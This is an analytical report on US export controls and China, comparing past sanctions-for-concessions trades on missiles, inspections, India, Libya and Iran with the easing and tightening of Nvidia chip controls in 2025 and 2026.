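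The two governments described their agreement differently. Baker announced that China "intended to adhere" to the limits, which he said covered two new missiles, the M-9 and the M-11. The Chinese foreign ministry said China "may consider observing" the limits. Washington insisted on a letter, received a secret one in February 1992 and lifted the sanctions that month. China cancelled a contract to sell M-9s to Syria.

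The agreement held for less than a year. In September 1992 Bush, who was behind in the presidential race, approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. Beijing considered this a breach of a 1982 American promise to limit and gradually reduce such sales. Two months later China delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan, according to later testimony by a former CIA official. Medeiros thinks the delivery was probably retaliation.

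China could also argue that the delivery broke no promise. The M-11's advertised range was 290 kilometres with an 800-kilogram payload, just short of the 300-kilometre limit. But missiles fly further with lighter loads, and with 500 kilograms the M-11 could exceed the limit. Chinese officials relied on the advertised figures, while American officials relied on what the missile could do. Baker later conceded that the 1991 pledge probably hadn't covered the M-11. Thirty years later, Nvidia's A800 was similarly just under a limit on the speed of data exchange.

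A false accusation in July 1993 made things worse. The CIA believed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. President Jiang Zemin personally assured the American ambassador that it was not. American ships and aircraft followed the ship for weeks until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. The United States neither apologised nor paid compensation, and Chinese officials who had been inclined to believe American intelligence stopped trusting it.

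In August 1993, the Clinton administration imposed new sanctions on ten Chinese organisations over the Pakistani missiles. A senior Chinese diplomat replied that China had made its pledge in exchange for the lifting of the 1991 sanctions, and would have to reconsider it. Within weeks, American officials offered to waive the new sanctions for a firmer commitment, but China would not negotiate. Clinton then approved the sale of a supercomputer and exempted commercial communications satellites from the sanctions. These concessions brought Chinese diplomats back to the talks but produced no agreement, and may have left China with less to gain from one.

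The talks advanced only after June 1994, when Clinton stopped making China's normal trade terms depend on its human rights record. In a joint US-Chinese statement that October, China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, whatever range the seller advertised, and the United States lifted the sanctions.

After that, Medeiros finds, China no longer exported complete missiles above the limit. Chinese firms sold components and machine tools instead, and helped Pakistan build a missile factory. In 1995 Chinese officials told the Americans for the first time that their pledge did not cover the regime's list of controlled parts and technologies.

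The United States made a much larger offer in 1998. It would support Chinese membership of the regime, allow more satellite launches and permanently waive the satellite sanctions imposed after Tiananmen. In return, China would control exports of missile technology and stop helping certain foreign programmes. China refused. Medeiros argues that the United States had misjudged what China wanted, because Chinese leaders now saw missile exports mainly as leverage over US policy on Taiwan. That June, Clinton said publicly in China that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, and China promised not to assist nuclear-capable missile programmes in India or Pakistan.

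China's help to Pakistan increased again within months. *China and Non-Proliferation*, an account in The National Interest by a participant in the talks, links the increase to the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of May 1998 and to China's new quarrels with Washington, including the one over NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2000 the United States stopped processing satellite licences.

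The last trade, in November 2000, was the clearest. On 21 November China publicly promised not to help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and to publish a list of missile-related goods that would need an export licence. Scoblic (2000) reported in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* that less than an hour later the State Department announced it would resume processing satellite applications and waive sanctions for past sales. The Congressional Research Service (2002) also describes the waiver and the satellite licences as given in return for the pledge.

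By August 2001 there were reports of a new shipment of missile parts to Pakistan. Chinese officials eventually argued that the pledge did not apply to contracts signed before November 2000. In September the United States sanctioned the company involved and stopped satellite licences again. China did publish its missile export rules in August 2002, almost two years after promising them. Ten years later, *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2012) still listed Pakistan among the reported recipients of Chinese technology.

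The United States lifted its restrictions each time it had promised to. China made real but narrow concessions, and each dispute exposed a gap in the previous pledge, first over the M-11's range, then over components, then over old contracts. Medeiros calls the results on missiles limited and thinks American policy worked much better on China's nuclear exports. He credits American diplomacy with much of China's broader turn against proliferation, and took the same view in a later book, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's *Reluctant Restraint*.

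But Chinese firms also had commercial reasons to stop selling whole missiles. The Iran-Iraq war had ended, cheap Russian weapons were flooding the market, and launching satellites had become more profitable than most missile deals. The satellite licences may therefore have helped more by giving the firms another source of income than by rewarding promises.

### Inspections of Chinese companies since 2022

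On 7 October 2022, the day it issued the chip controls, BIS also set out a condition concerning end-use checks that the Chinese government could meet. In these checks, American officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether it has the goods it bought and is using them as it said it would. Officials need the Chinese commerce ministry's help for these visits. The ministry had not allowed one in more than two years, according to *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (2023), testimony to Congress by the official then in charge of enforcing export controls.

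BIS keeps an Unverified List of foreign organisations whose legitimacy it could not confirm. Exporters may still sell to them, but lose the use of licence exceptions and have to collect a signed statement from the buyer for goods that need no licence. The Entity List is much harsher. BIS now connected the two lists with deadlines:

| Time since BIS asked for a check | What BIS could do if the host government had still not allowed it |
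|---|---|
| 60 days | Put the company on the Unverified List |
| 120 days | Start moving the company to the Entity List |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List that day, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies, according to its *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022). The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains that the second 60 days began at once for organisations already on the list. Their deadline was therefore 6 December.

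Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022) reported that Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said on 6 December that China's commerce ministry had become "more forthcoming". Nine days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) announced that BIS was taking a net total of 25 Chinese organisations off its restricted lists after successful checks. It also announced that BIS was moving nine Russian organisations from the Unverified List to the Entity List because Russia had kept blocking checks. BIS had now carried out both its promise and its threat, although it gave up little by acting against Russia, which was already under heavy export restrictions over its invasion of Ukraine.

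In August 2023, BIS removed another 27 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List and credited the policy for the removals (*Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List*, 2023). Axelrod counted more than 130 checks in China in the policy's first year, the most ever.

The Chinese government presented all of this as cooperation, not as giving in. In December 2022 the commerce ministry condemned the Entity List additions announced that day but welcomed the 25 removals. According to China Daily (2022), the ministry said the removals showed that the two sides could address specific concerns "through communication on the basis of mutual respect". A foreign ministry spokesman used almost the same words about the removals in August 2023, according to Global Times. It probably helped that the demand was procedural, because Chinese officials could call their compliance routine cooperation.

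The end of China's coronavirus lockdowns is one of several other possible explanations for the change. Axelrod himself dated the better cooperation from then, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). The lockdowns may explain part of the earlier backlog. But China dropped most of its coronavirus restrictions on 7 December 2022, the day after Estevez reported the improvement, so reopening can't easily explain the first results.

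Diplomacy may have affected the timing of the second batch of removals. BIS announced them in August, less than a week before Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo arrived in China, according to The Star's *27 Chinese entities taken off US ‘unverified’ list* (2023). However, BIS needed completed checks before it could remove the entities.

BIS took nine Chinese organisations off the list on 7 October itself, after verifying them. Some checks had presumably gone ahead before the deadlines existed, which is hard to reconcile with Axelrod's account that there were none for more than two years. Estevez also warned that he had seen such changes of attitude before. Still, the number of checks jumped to 130 so soon after BIS announced the deadlines that the deadlines probably had a substantial effect.

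The cooperation was incomplete. Another enforcement official, Kurland (2024), testified that BIS added 31 organisations in China to the Unverified List during 2023 because it could not schedule checks in time. A single rule that December added 13 Chinese entities, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Entities to Unverified List* (2023). The number of completed checks also does not measure their quality, which members of Congress doubted. A House committee called on the Commerce Department to renegotiate its inspection agreement with China because the department could not conduct "meaningful end-use checks", according to a law firm's summary, *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*.

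The promise was easy to keep because the demand was small and BIS could see for itself whether China had met it. It also helped that a single official, the deputy assistant secretary for export enforcement, decides who comes off the Unverified List, whereas removal from the Entity List takes a unanimous vote of several departments.

The promise covered little, as Yangtze Memory's case shows. BIS moved the company to the Entity List in December 2022 for reasons it described as unrelated to inspections. A successful check could remove one reason for restricting a company, but BIS had never said that passing one would keep the company off every list.

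### India, 2004 to 2011

After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions and put many Indian organisations on the Entity List. One was the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), which was listed because rockets that launch satellites use much the same technology as missiles.

In January 2004 the United States and India announced a plan to cooperate in civilian nuclear energy, space and high-technology trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *India* (2004) says the plan would proceed through "reciprocal steps that build on each other". The United States wanted India to tighten its export laws and keep American goods out of weapons programmes. In return, the United States would ease its own controls in phases. The governments published this general sequence and announced steps as they took them, but they published no checklist like the deadlines for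 inspections in China.

The United States took its first steps in September 2004, when BIS removed ISRO's headquarters from the Entity List and relaxed some licensing rules. At least seven ISRO subsidiaries stayed on the list, SpaceWar reported, although officials would now consider sales to them case by case. Some Indians thought India had received too little in return. *A small step in response to India's big leap* (Varadarajan, 2004), published in The Hindu, said that India might have taken a bigger step than the United States.

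India continued anyway, and in May 2005 its parliament passed a law against exporting goods and technology for weapons of mass destruction. India and the United States declared the plan complete in July. In August the Bureau of Industry and Security (2005) removed more Indian organisations from the Entity List and dropped licence requirements that the United States had maintained on its own, outside the international export-control groups.

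The rest of ISRO stayed on the list until January 2011, although removing ISRO had been a stated goal of the 2004 plan, according to SpaceNews. The promise was kept despite the long delay and changes of government in both countries. India elected a new government in May 2004, before the first American concession, and Barack Obama completed the relief that George W. Bush had begun.

The share of American exports to India that needed a licence fell from 25 percent in 1999 to 0.1 percent, according to Carnegie India (2024). That fall overstates what the trade achieved, because the 1999 figure reflects the restrictions that followed the nuclear tests. Bush lifted many of those in 2001, when he wanted India's and Pakistan's help after the September 11 attacks.

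India had another reason to pass its law. In April 2004 the UN Security Council required all countries to adopt controls of this kind. The Bush administration also wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China, so it might have eased the restrictions even if the law had been weaker.

Although India's nuclear weapons tests had prompted the restrictions, the United States did not ask India to give up its nuclear weapons. It accepted a smaller concession that suited India's interests. A comparable trade over chips might ask Beijing for reliable safeguards against smuggling to weapons laboratories, without seeking limits on the rest of China's military modernisation.

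### Libya, 2003 to 2006

Libya gave up much more. In March 2003 Libyan officials offered to discuss their weapons programmes with Britain, and secret talks with the British and Americans followed. The UN sanctions over the Lockerbie bombing had ended by September, but the United States still banned most trade, investment and travel. In October Italian authorities searched a ship bound for Libya and found parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.

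No public document listed what Libya would receive. Bush promised only that the United States would return Libya's good faith and that better relations were possible. In practice, relief followed dismantlement in steps:

| Period | What Libya did | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| January to February 2004 | Let American and British teams fly out nuclear equipment and weapon designs | Ended its restrictions on travel to Libya |
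| March to April 2004 | Gave up more centrifuge and missile parts, and destroyed thousands of empty chemical bombs | Allowed most trade and investment |
| By September 2004 | Finished most of the nuclear and missile dismantlement | Ended the remaining trade sanctions and released frozen assets |
| May to June 2006 | Had continued to cooperate against terrorism | Restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism |

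This order let each side see the other perform before taking the next step. Libya used a similar arrangement to protect itself in the Lockerbie settlement. It agreed to pay $10 million for each of the 270 victims: $4 million when the UN sanctions ended, $4 million when the American trade sanctions ended and $2 million when Libya came off the terrorism list. This gave the families a financial reason to support lifting these restrictions. When the United States missed the deadline for taking Libya off the list, Libya withheld the last payment until a wider settlement in 2008.

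Both sides largely kept the promises they had made openly in 2003. The sanctions ended, though Qaddafi complained that the rewards were disappointing. But he had hidden a stock of artillery shells filled with mustard agent from inspectors, which Libya's new government declared after his fall.

Other governments remember the case mainly for Qaddafi's overthrow in 2011. His forces were advancing on rebels in Benghazi when the Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians. The United States and its allies bombed his forces for months, and in October rebels captured and killed him. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said the deal had been a way to disarm Libya before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, also called Qaddafi's surrender of his nuclear equipment a mistake. When John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser,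 proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, the North Koreans threatened to cancel a planned summit.

These statements are weak evidence that what happened in Libya changed anyone's decisions. North Korea had tested two nuclear weapons before 2011, and both governments had an interest in blaming American bad faith for programmes they wanted to keep. The United States had also not promised to protect Qaddafi from an uprising, although a leader who gives up weapons probably cares more about staying alive than about the wording of a sanctions deal.

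China's leaders have nuclear weapons, so they need not fear Qaddafi's fate. The comparable risk for them is that the United States lifts the chip controls as promised but then uses China's concession against it in another dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

### Iran, 2015 to 2018

The agreement with Iran was far more detailed than Libya's. In July 2015 Iran and six powers, including the United States and China, published more than a hundred pages of terms. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade, and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it. It also had to cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to sites throughout its nuclear supply chain.

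Iran had to meet its commitments before it received the main sanctions relief. It disconnected the centrifuges, shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. The IAEA confirmed on 16 January 2016 that Iran had taken the required steps, and the relief took effect the same day. The European Union ended its oil embargo, and the United States waived its sanctions on foreign companies that did business with Iran. Iran's oil exports then roughly doubled.

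The relief was still worth less than Iran had hoped. The United States kept its own trade embargo and its sanctions over terrorism and human rights. Large European banks, which had paid heavy fines for breaking American sanctions, mostly avoided business with Iran. So a sender can do everything it promised and still disappoint the target if companies fear that the restrictions will come back.

Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran on 8 May 2018 and had reimposed all the American sanctions by November. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits on enrichment. The exceptions it found were minor, such as two occasions in 2016 when Iran slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors. Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. These were mainly objections to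 the terms Obama had accepted, and better compliance by Iran would not have answered them.

American law made it easy for Trump to leave the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. The deal was not a treaty, and Congress had not repealed the sanctions. Presidents had to sign waivers every few months to keep the sanctions suspended, so Trump could restore much of the pressure by declining to sign.

Iran stayed within the main limits for another year while European governments looked for ways to keep trade going. It then broke them one at a time, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

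The agreement also had a snapback, a procedure for quickly restoring UN sanctions. If a participant reported a serious breach to the Security Council, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the old sanctions returning, although they could veto new ones. The United States tried to use the procedure in 2020, but most Council members replied that it had given up that right when it left the agreement.

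Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on 28 August 2025. They cited Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium and its obstruction of inspectors. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA. On 19 September only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time. The snapback procedure would have expired three weeks later. Iran, Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force.

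The procedure worked as its drafters intended, since a veto could not stop it, but it protected only the side granting relief. When the United States withdrew relief in 2018 without a finding that Iran had broken the agreement's limits, Iran had no equivalent way to restore it and could only resume the work it had given up. China helped negotiate the agreement and watched it fail, so its officials already know that a new American president can withdraw promised relief.

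### Comparing the five trades

| Case | What was restricted | What the sender asked for | Terms in writing | What the target did | What the sender did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, missiles | Satellites and fast computers | An end to exports of certain missiles and parts | Secret letter in 1992, public statements in 1994 and 2000 | Stopped selling complete missiles above the limit but kept selling parts | Lifted restrictions in 1992, 1994 and 2000 | New disputes and new restrictions |
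| China, inspections | Trade with companies on the Unverified List | Timely end-use checks | Public, with deadlines | Allowed more than 130 checks in a year | Removed 52 organisations after the policy began | Better access, with some continued delays |
| India | Space and other sensitive technology | Stronger export controls | Public outline of phased steps | Passed a new law in 2005 | Eased controls in stages until 2011 | Lasting relief and closer relations |
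| Libya | Most trade, investment and travel | An end to its weapons programmes | No public list of rewards | Gave up nearly all of them, but hid some chemical shells | Lifted sanctions in stages by 2006 | Western military intervention in 2011 |
| Iran | Oil sales, banking and other trade | Limits on nuclear work, with inspections | Public and very detailed | Kept the main limits until 2019 | Gave relief in 2016 and withdrew it in 2018 | Iran broke the limits, and UN sanctions returned in 2025 |

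Iran's agreement had the most detailed terms of the five and collapsed. Libya's had almost no public terms, but the United States still delivered the relief. Written conditions are therefore not always necessary for a trade, and they are not enough to secure lasting relief. The missile case shows that they can narrow the room for argument about whether a party has complied. They could not stop Bush from selling fighters to Taiwan or Trump from rejecting a deal he disliked.

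In all five cases, the sender lifted restrictions after the target made a concession. But these are all deals that the two sides reached and began to carry out. They exclude Pompeo's twelve demands of Iran, and offers that targets rejected because they expected to be cheated. A success rate based on these five would therefore not be a reliable estimate of the chance that a new offer to China would succeed.

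The five cases also cannot separate the possible causes, because clear terms, small demands and good relations tend to occur together. The demand on India was modest, but the United States also wanted good relations with India. The inspections policy had clear public deadlines, but it also asked for very little.

A few cases can disprove claims that something never happens. The Chinese government has changed its conduct under American technology restrictions, at least on narrow matters that it could present as cooperation. American officials have taken Chinese companies off a list after the Chinese government did what they asked. But a president has also withdrawn relief from a country that inspectors had found to be complying with the main limits, so Beijing could reasonably worry about the same happening to it.

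The missile case is the closest precedent for the chip controls because it involved the same two governments and offered advanced technology in return for military restraint. Its relief lasted 18 months from February 1992, a little over five years from October 1994 and ten months from November 2000. Chinese companies earned fees for launching American-made satellites but did not keep the satellites, so the United States could end the benefit by refusing the next licence. By contrast, chips that reach a Chinese data centre keep working after the licences stop.

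## What did the United States get when it eased chip controls in 2025 and 2026?

The United States cannot recall a chip after delivery, so it had good reason to decide what it wanted from China before selling any. Between April 2025 and November 2026, it eased and tightened the controls several times. The easing brought it some money and helped restore supplies of Chinese minerals. In the published terms, the United States did not ask the Chinese government for anything on nuclear weapons, military AI or surveillance, the conduct BIS had cited in 2022.

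The table groups the main steps by who had to meet the terms: the chip seller, the Chinese buyer, or the Chinese government.

| Date | What the United States did | Terms | Who had to meet them | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | None | Nobody | No direct retaliation |
| July 2025 | Lifted limits on chip-design software | China approves mineral exports | Chinese government | Promised to approve qualifying applications |
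| July to August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 | 15% of revenue | Exporter | Discouraged purchases |
| September 2025 | Extended the Entity List to affiliates of listed firms | None | Nobody | Widened its rare-earth controls |
| November 2025 | Suspended the affiliates rule | China suspends its new rare-earth controls | Chinese government | Suspended them |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Opened H200 sales to case-by-case review | 25% charge, testing, volume limits, user screening | Exporter and buyer | Limited imports |
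| November 2026 | Restricted the rental of computing power abroad | Licences for data centres and their suppliers | Exporter and data-centre operator | Threatened countermeasures |

### The H20

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China anyway, and five days later it said the requirement would apply indefinitely. The government cited the risk that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Officials made the change by letter to Nvidia, so Beijing had neither a published rule nor a published way to get it lifted. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and materials it could no longer use.

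China was meanwhile using minerals to put pressure on the United States. It had begun requiring export licences for certain rare earths that April, in response to Trump's tariffs, and slow approvals soon left carmakers short of magnets. After talks in London in June, the Chinese commerce ministry announced that it would approve qualifying applications and that the United States would cancel some restrictions in return. Within a week, the United States lifted its limits on chip-design software.

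Nvidia announced in mid-July that the US government had promised it H20 licences as well. Lutnick described them as part of the same bargain over magnets, but neither government published terms linking the licences to rare earths, so outsiders can't check whether there was such an exchange.

The only term that became public was a payment by the exporter. In August, Trump said that he had asked Nvidia for 20 percent of its H20 revenue from China and that Jensen Huang had bargained him down to 15. At the end of that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published a regulation to collect the money. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so it was doubtful that the government could legally collect it.

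Beijing showed little interest in the chip. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track it or shut it down. The regulator cited proposals in Congress for location tracking. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying H20s, and Lutnick's remark about getting developers "addicted" is unlikely to have reassured them. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter when the licence requirement began to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Fifteen percent of $50 million is $7.5 million, a trivial sum for either government.

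### Rare earths for the affiliates rule

The clearest exchange of the period involved the affiliates rule, not chips. The Entity List had previously covered subsidiaries only if BIS named them. On 29 September 2025, BIS began automatically applying the same restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms as to its owners. The rule immediately covered thousands of companies.

China responded on 9 October by "dramatically" widening its rare-earth controls and adding industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The new rules also covered goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers chips made in Taiwan. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff.

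On 30 October Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to suspend the US affiliates rule and China's October controls for a year each. The suspensions took effect within days of each other in November.

In this deal, the United States openly made relief depend on something only the Chinese government could do, and both governments kept their promises. The deal was easy to keep. Each side could see at once whether the other had suspended its rule, and could reinstate its own if the other cheated. Neither had to admit inspectors or give up anything it could not recover.

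The exchange mostly returned both sides to where they had been in September, because each gave up a restriction that was only weeks old. China kept the rare-earth licensing it had introduced in April. The United States gained relief from a threat that its own rule had helped to provoke, although China had probably prepared its controls in advance.

Gallium was a more substantial gain. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for the Biden administration's chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which is used in chips and military equipment. After Busan, China suspended this ban too, although the United States had not withdrawn the chip controls that prompted it.

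On 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension of its October controls by two months, to 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi had already agreed to extend to the same date their wider truce, which includes the suspension of the affiliates rule.

### The H200

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after Busan, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved customers in China. He said that Xi had "responded positively" and that the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. He did not name anything that China had agreed to do. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the decision followed months of lobbying by Huang.

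The United States would take 25 percent this time, on a firmer legal basis. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the January 2026 BIS rule required a US laboratory to test each shipment before it went to China. The government could therefore charge a tariff when the chips arrived in the United States for testing, which avoided the ban on export taxes.

The other terms in the BIS rule, such as the volume cap and the screening of remote users, applied to Nvidia and its customers. Screening comes closest to addressing the concerns of 2022 because it is meant to keep military users off the chips, but a company such as Tencent can satisfy it on its own.

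BIS approved about ten Chinese buyers, but very little happened for months. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the quantity of H200s shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

By then Beijing was the main obstacle. It had set up its own case-by-case review, so a Chinese company that wanted H200s needed permission from both governments. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under this system in August. The United States had allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

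Many of the H200s that the United States licensed for China seem to have stopped in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported in early November that about 600,000 were in storage there, and attributed the delay to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips already had American licences, but they still needed Beijing's approval to enter the mainland.

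Nvidia's reported sales are hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At a plausible $25,000 each, that is 96,000 chips, or about a sixth of the stockpile. That total is consistent with another report that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia may not yet have recorded the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the stockpile estimate, which came from two unnamed people, may be too high.

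If the lower figure is right, the sales did little to weaken denial. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, and Epoch AI estimated the world's computing power in May 2026 as equivalent to around 20 million H100s. So 96,000 chips would be about half a percent of the total, and the 600,000 in Hong Kong would be about 3 percent. Those 600,000 would matter much more if Beijing let them in. For most of 2026, Chinese import officials did more than BIS to keep H200s out of mainland data centres.

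A charge of 25 percent of the full price would come to $600 million on $2.4 billion of sales. The total could be several times higher if the United States also collected the tariff on the chips in Hong Kong when they passed through the country. The American treasury therefore probably got more from the H200 than from the H20. The United States was less successful in making Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, because that required Beijing to let them buy freely.

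On 17 November, Nvidia's Colette Kress said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and expected no such sales in the next quarter. She did not explain why or say whether sales would resume.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also legally use Nvidia's chips by renting them in other countries. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore rent Nvidia's best chips by the hour in Malaysia or Thailand, including models that no one could legally sell to it.

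China's access to rented data centres abroad mattered more than the H200. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecasts that these centres will supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and that smuggled chips will supply another 7 percent, according to The Straits Times.

The United States started to close off this route in 2026. In May it acted against sales to the overseas units of Chinese companies, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a much broader interim rule, which took effect three days later. BIS called the rule "a logical extension of existing controls" and warned that rented chips could train models that help to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber-espionage (*Addressing Remote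 Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

Under the rule, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese firms. The threshold is a combined total processing performance of 12 million. That is about 760 H200s, which score about 15,800 each, or roughly 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which score about 36,000 each. These are small numbers for anyone training a leading AI model.

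BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting its chips among them. Morrison Foerster explain that the licence requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips. Systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media are exempt.

Data centres that already served Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will review applications case by case, so it may approve some. But a Chinese company may still lose computing power it was renting legally. Morrison Foerster also says BIS makes "contestable" claims about whether some of the earlier arrangements were legal.

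The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the sender reports them. The rule gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a processor they make for an outside designer is not a restricted AI chip.

One part of the rule puts pressure on governments other than China's. BIS will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and threatens them with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower standing in the export-control system. Malaysia's government can infer from this what the United States wants it to do. The conditions on supplying Chinese firms, by contrast, apply to exporters and data-centre operators, and BIS's explanation includes no way for Beijing to have the requirement removed.

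Chinese conduct had some bearing on the timing. According to ABC News, American authorities suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese firms, diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang had resigned the week before over his relationship with a former head of Megaspeed, whom American officials suspect of spying for China. But the rule came soon after the Republicans lost the midterm elections, which strengthened calls in Washington for a harder line on Beijing.

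### A threat, a summit and a pause

China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that the restrictions "deviate from the important consensus" between the two presidents, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The foreign ministry also accused the United States of breaking the two sides' "common understandings", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

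Beijing's threat was as vague as the American controls. Beijing did not say whether the United States would have to withdraw the rule, delay it or merely grant licences generously to avoid retaliation. The vagueness helped China, because a precise demand would have committed it to retaliate when the rule took effect two days later.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that day. Xi had gone to the airport to welcome Trump, an honour he had not given any other foreign leader, and both men praised their friendship. According to the Chinese account in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), they promised an action plan for stable relations and more cooperation on AI and drug control. Neither government linked chips to their commitment that month on human involvement in military AI decisions.

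Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the talks did not settle the dispute over chip controls. Trump did not withdraw the new rule, and Xi did not accept it.

China could have retaliated a week later, without announcing anything, by letting its suspension of the gallium ban expire on 27 November. Instead, the commerce ministry extended the suspension on 24 November. On the same day, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced that it would buy 50 Boeing aircraft, which helped meet a promise China had made at a summit in May.

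These decisions followed Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive, which Trump had lobbied for. The Straits Times found no evidence of a connection, and China had probably planned the extension before Huang came back. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suggested that the early announcement might still have been a message to Trump. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai disagreed that China was rewarding Huang's return. He thought China was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce, while retaining a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American chip control went further.

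The next decisions are due close together. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, the public comment period on the new rule closes on 19 January, and existing data centres need their licences by 17 February.

### What Beijing could learn from this

The record supports the earlier suspicion that q, China's chance of relief without complying, is fairly high for the military concerns behind the chip controls. The United States went from banning the H20 to permitting the H200 in eight months. A Chinese official who had argued in April 2025 for concessions on military AI to get better chips would have seen by December that China could get them without those concessions.

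The same record provides almost no evidence about p, China's chance of lasting relief if it complies with a military demand, because the United States never offered relief in exchange for meeting one. There is more evidence on minerals, where China agreed to release rare earths and got relief, first on chip-design software and then on the affiliates rule. These deals suggest that American promises can be worth something to Beijing if they are narrow and both sides do their part at about the same time.

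The two deals also suggest that China should keep control of something the United States needs. Its mineral controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war, and both deals rewarded it for easing restrictions it had imposed that same year. A government that gets relief from export controls by lifting its own countermeasures has a reason to prepare more of them, and may see less need to change the conduct that prompted the controls.

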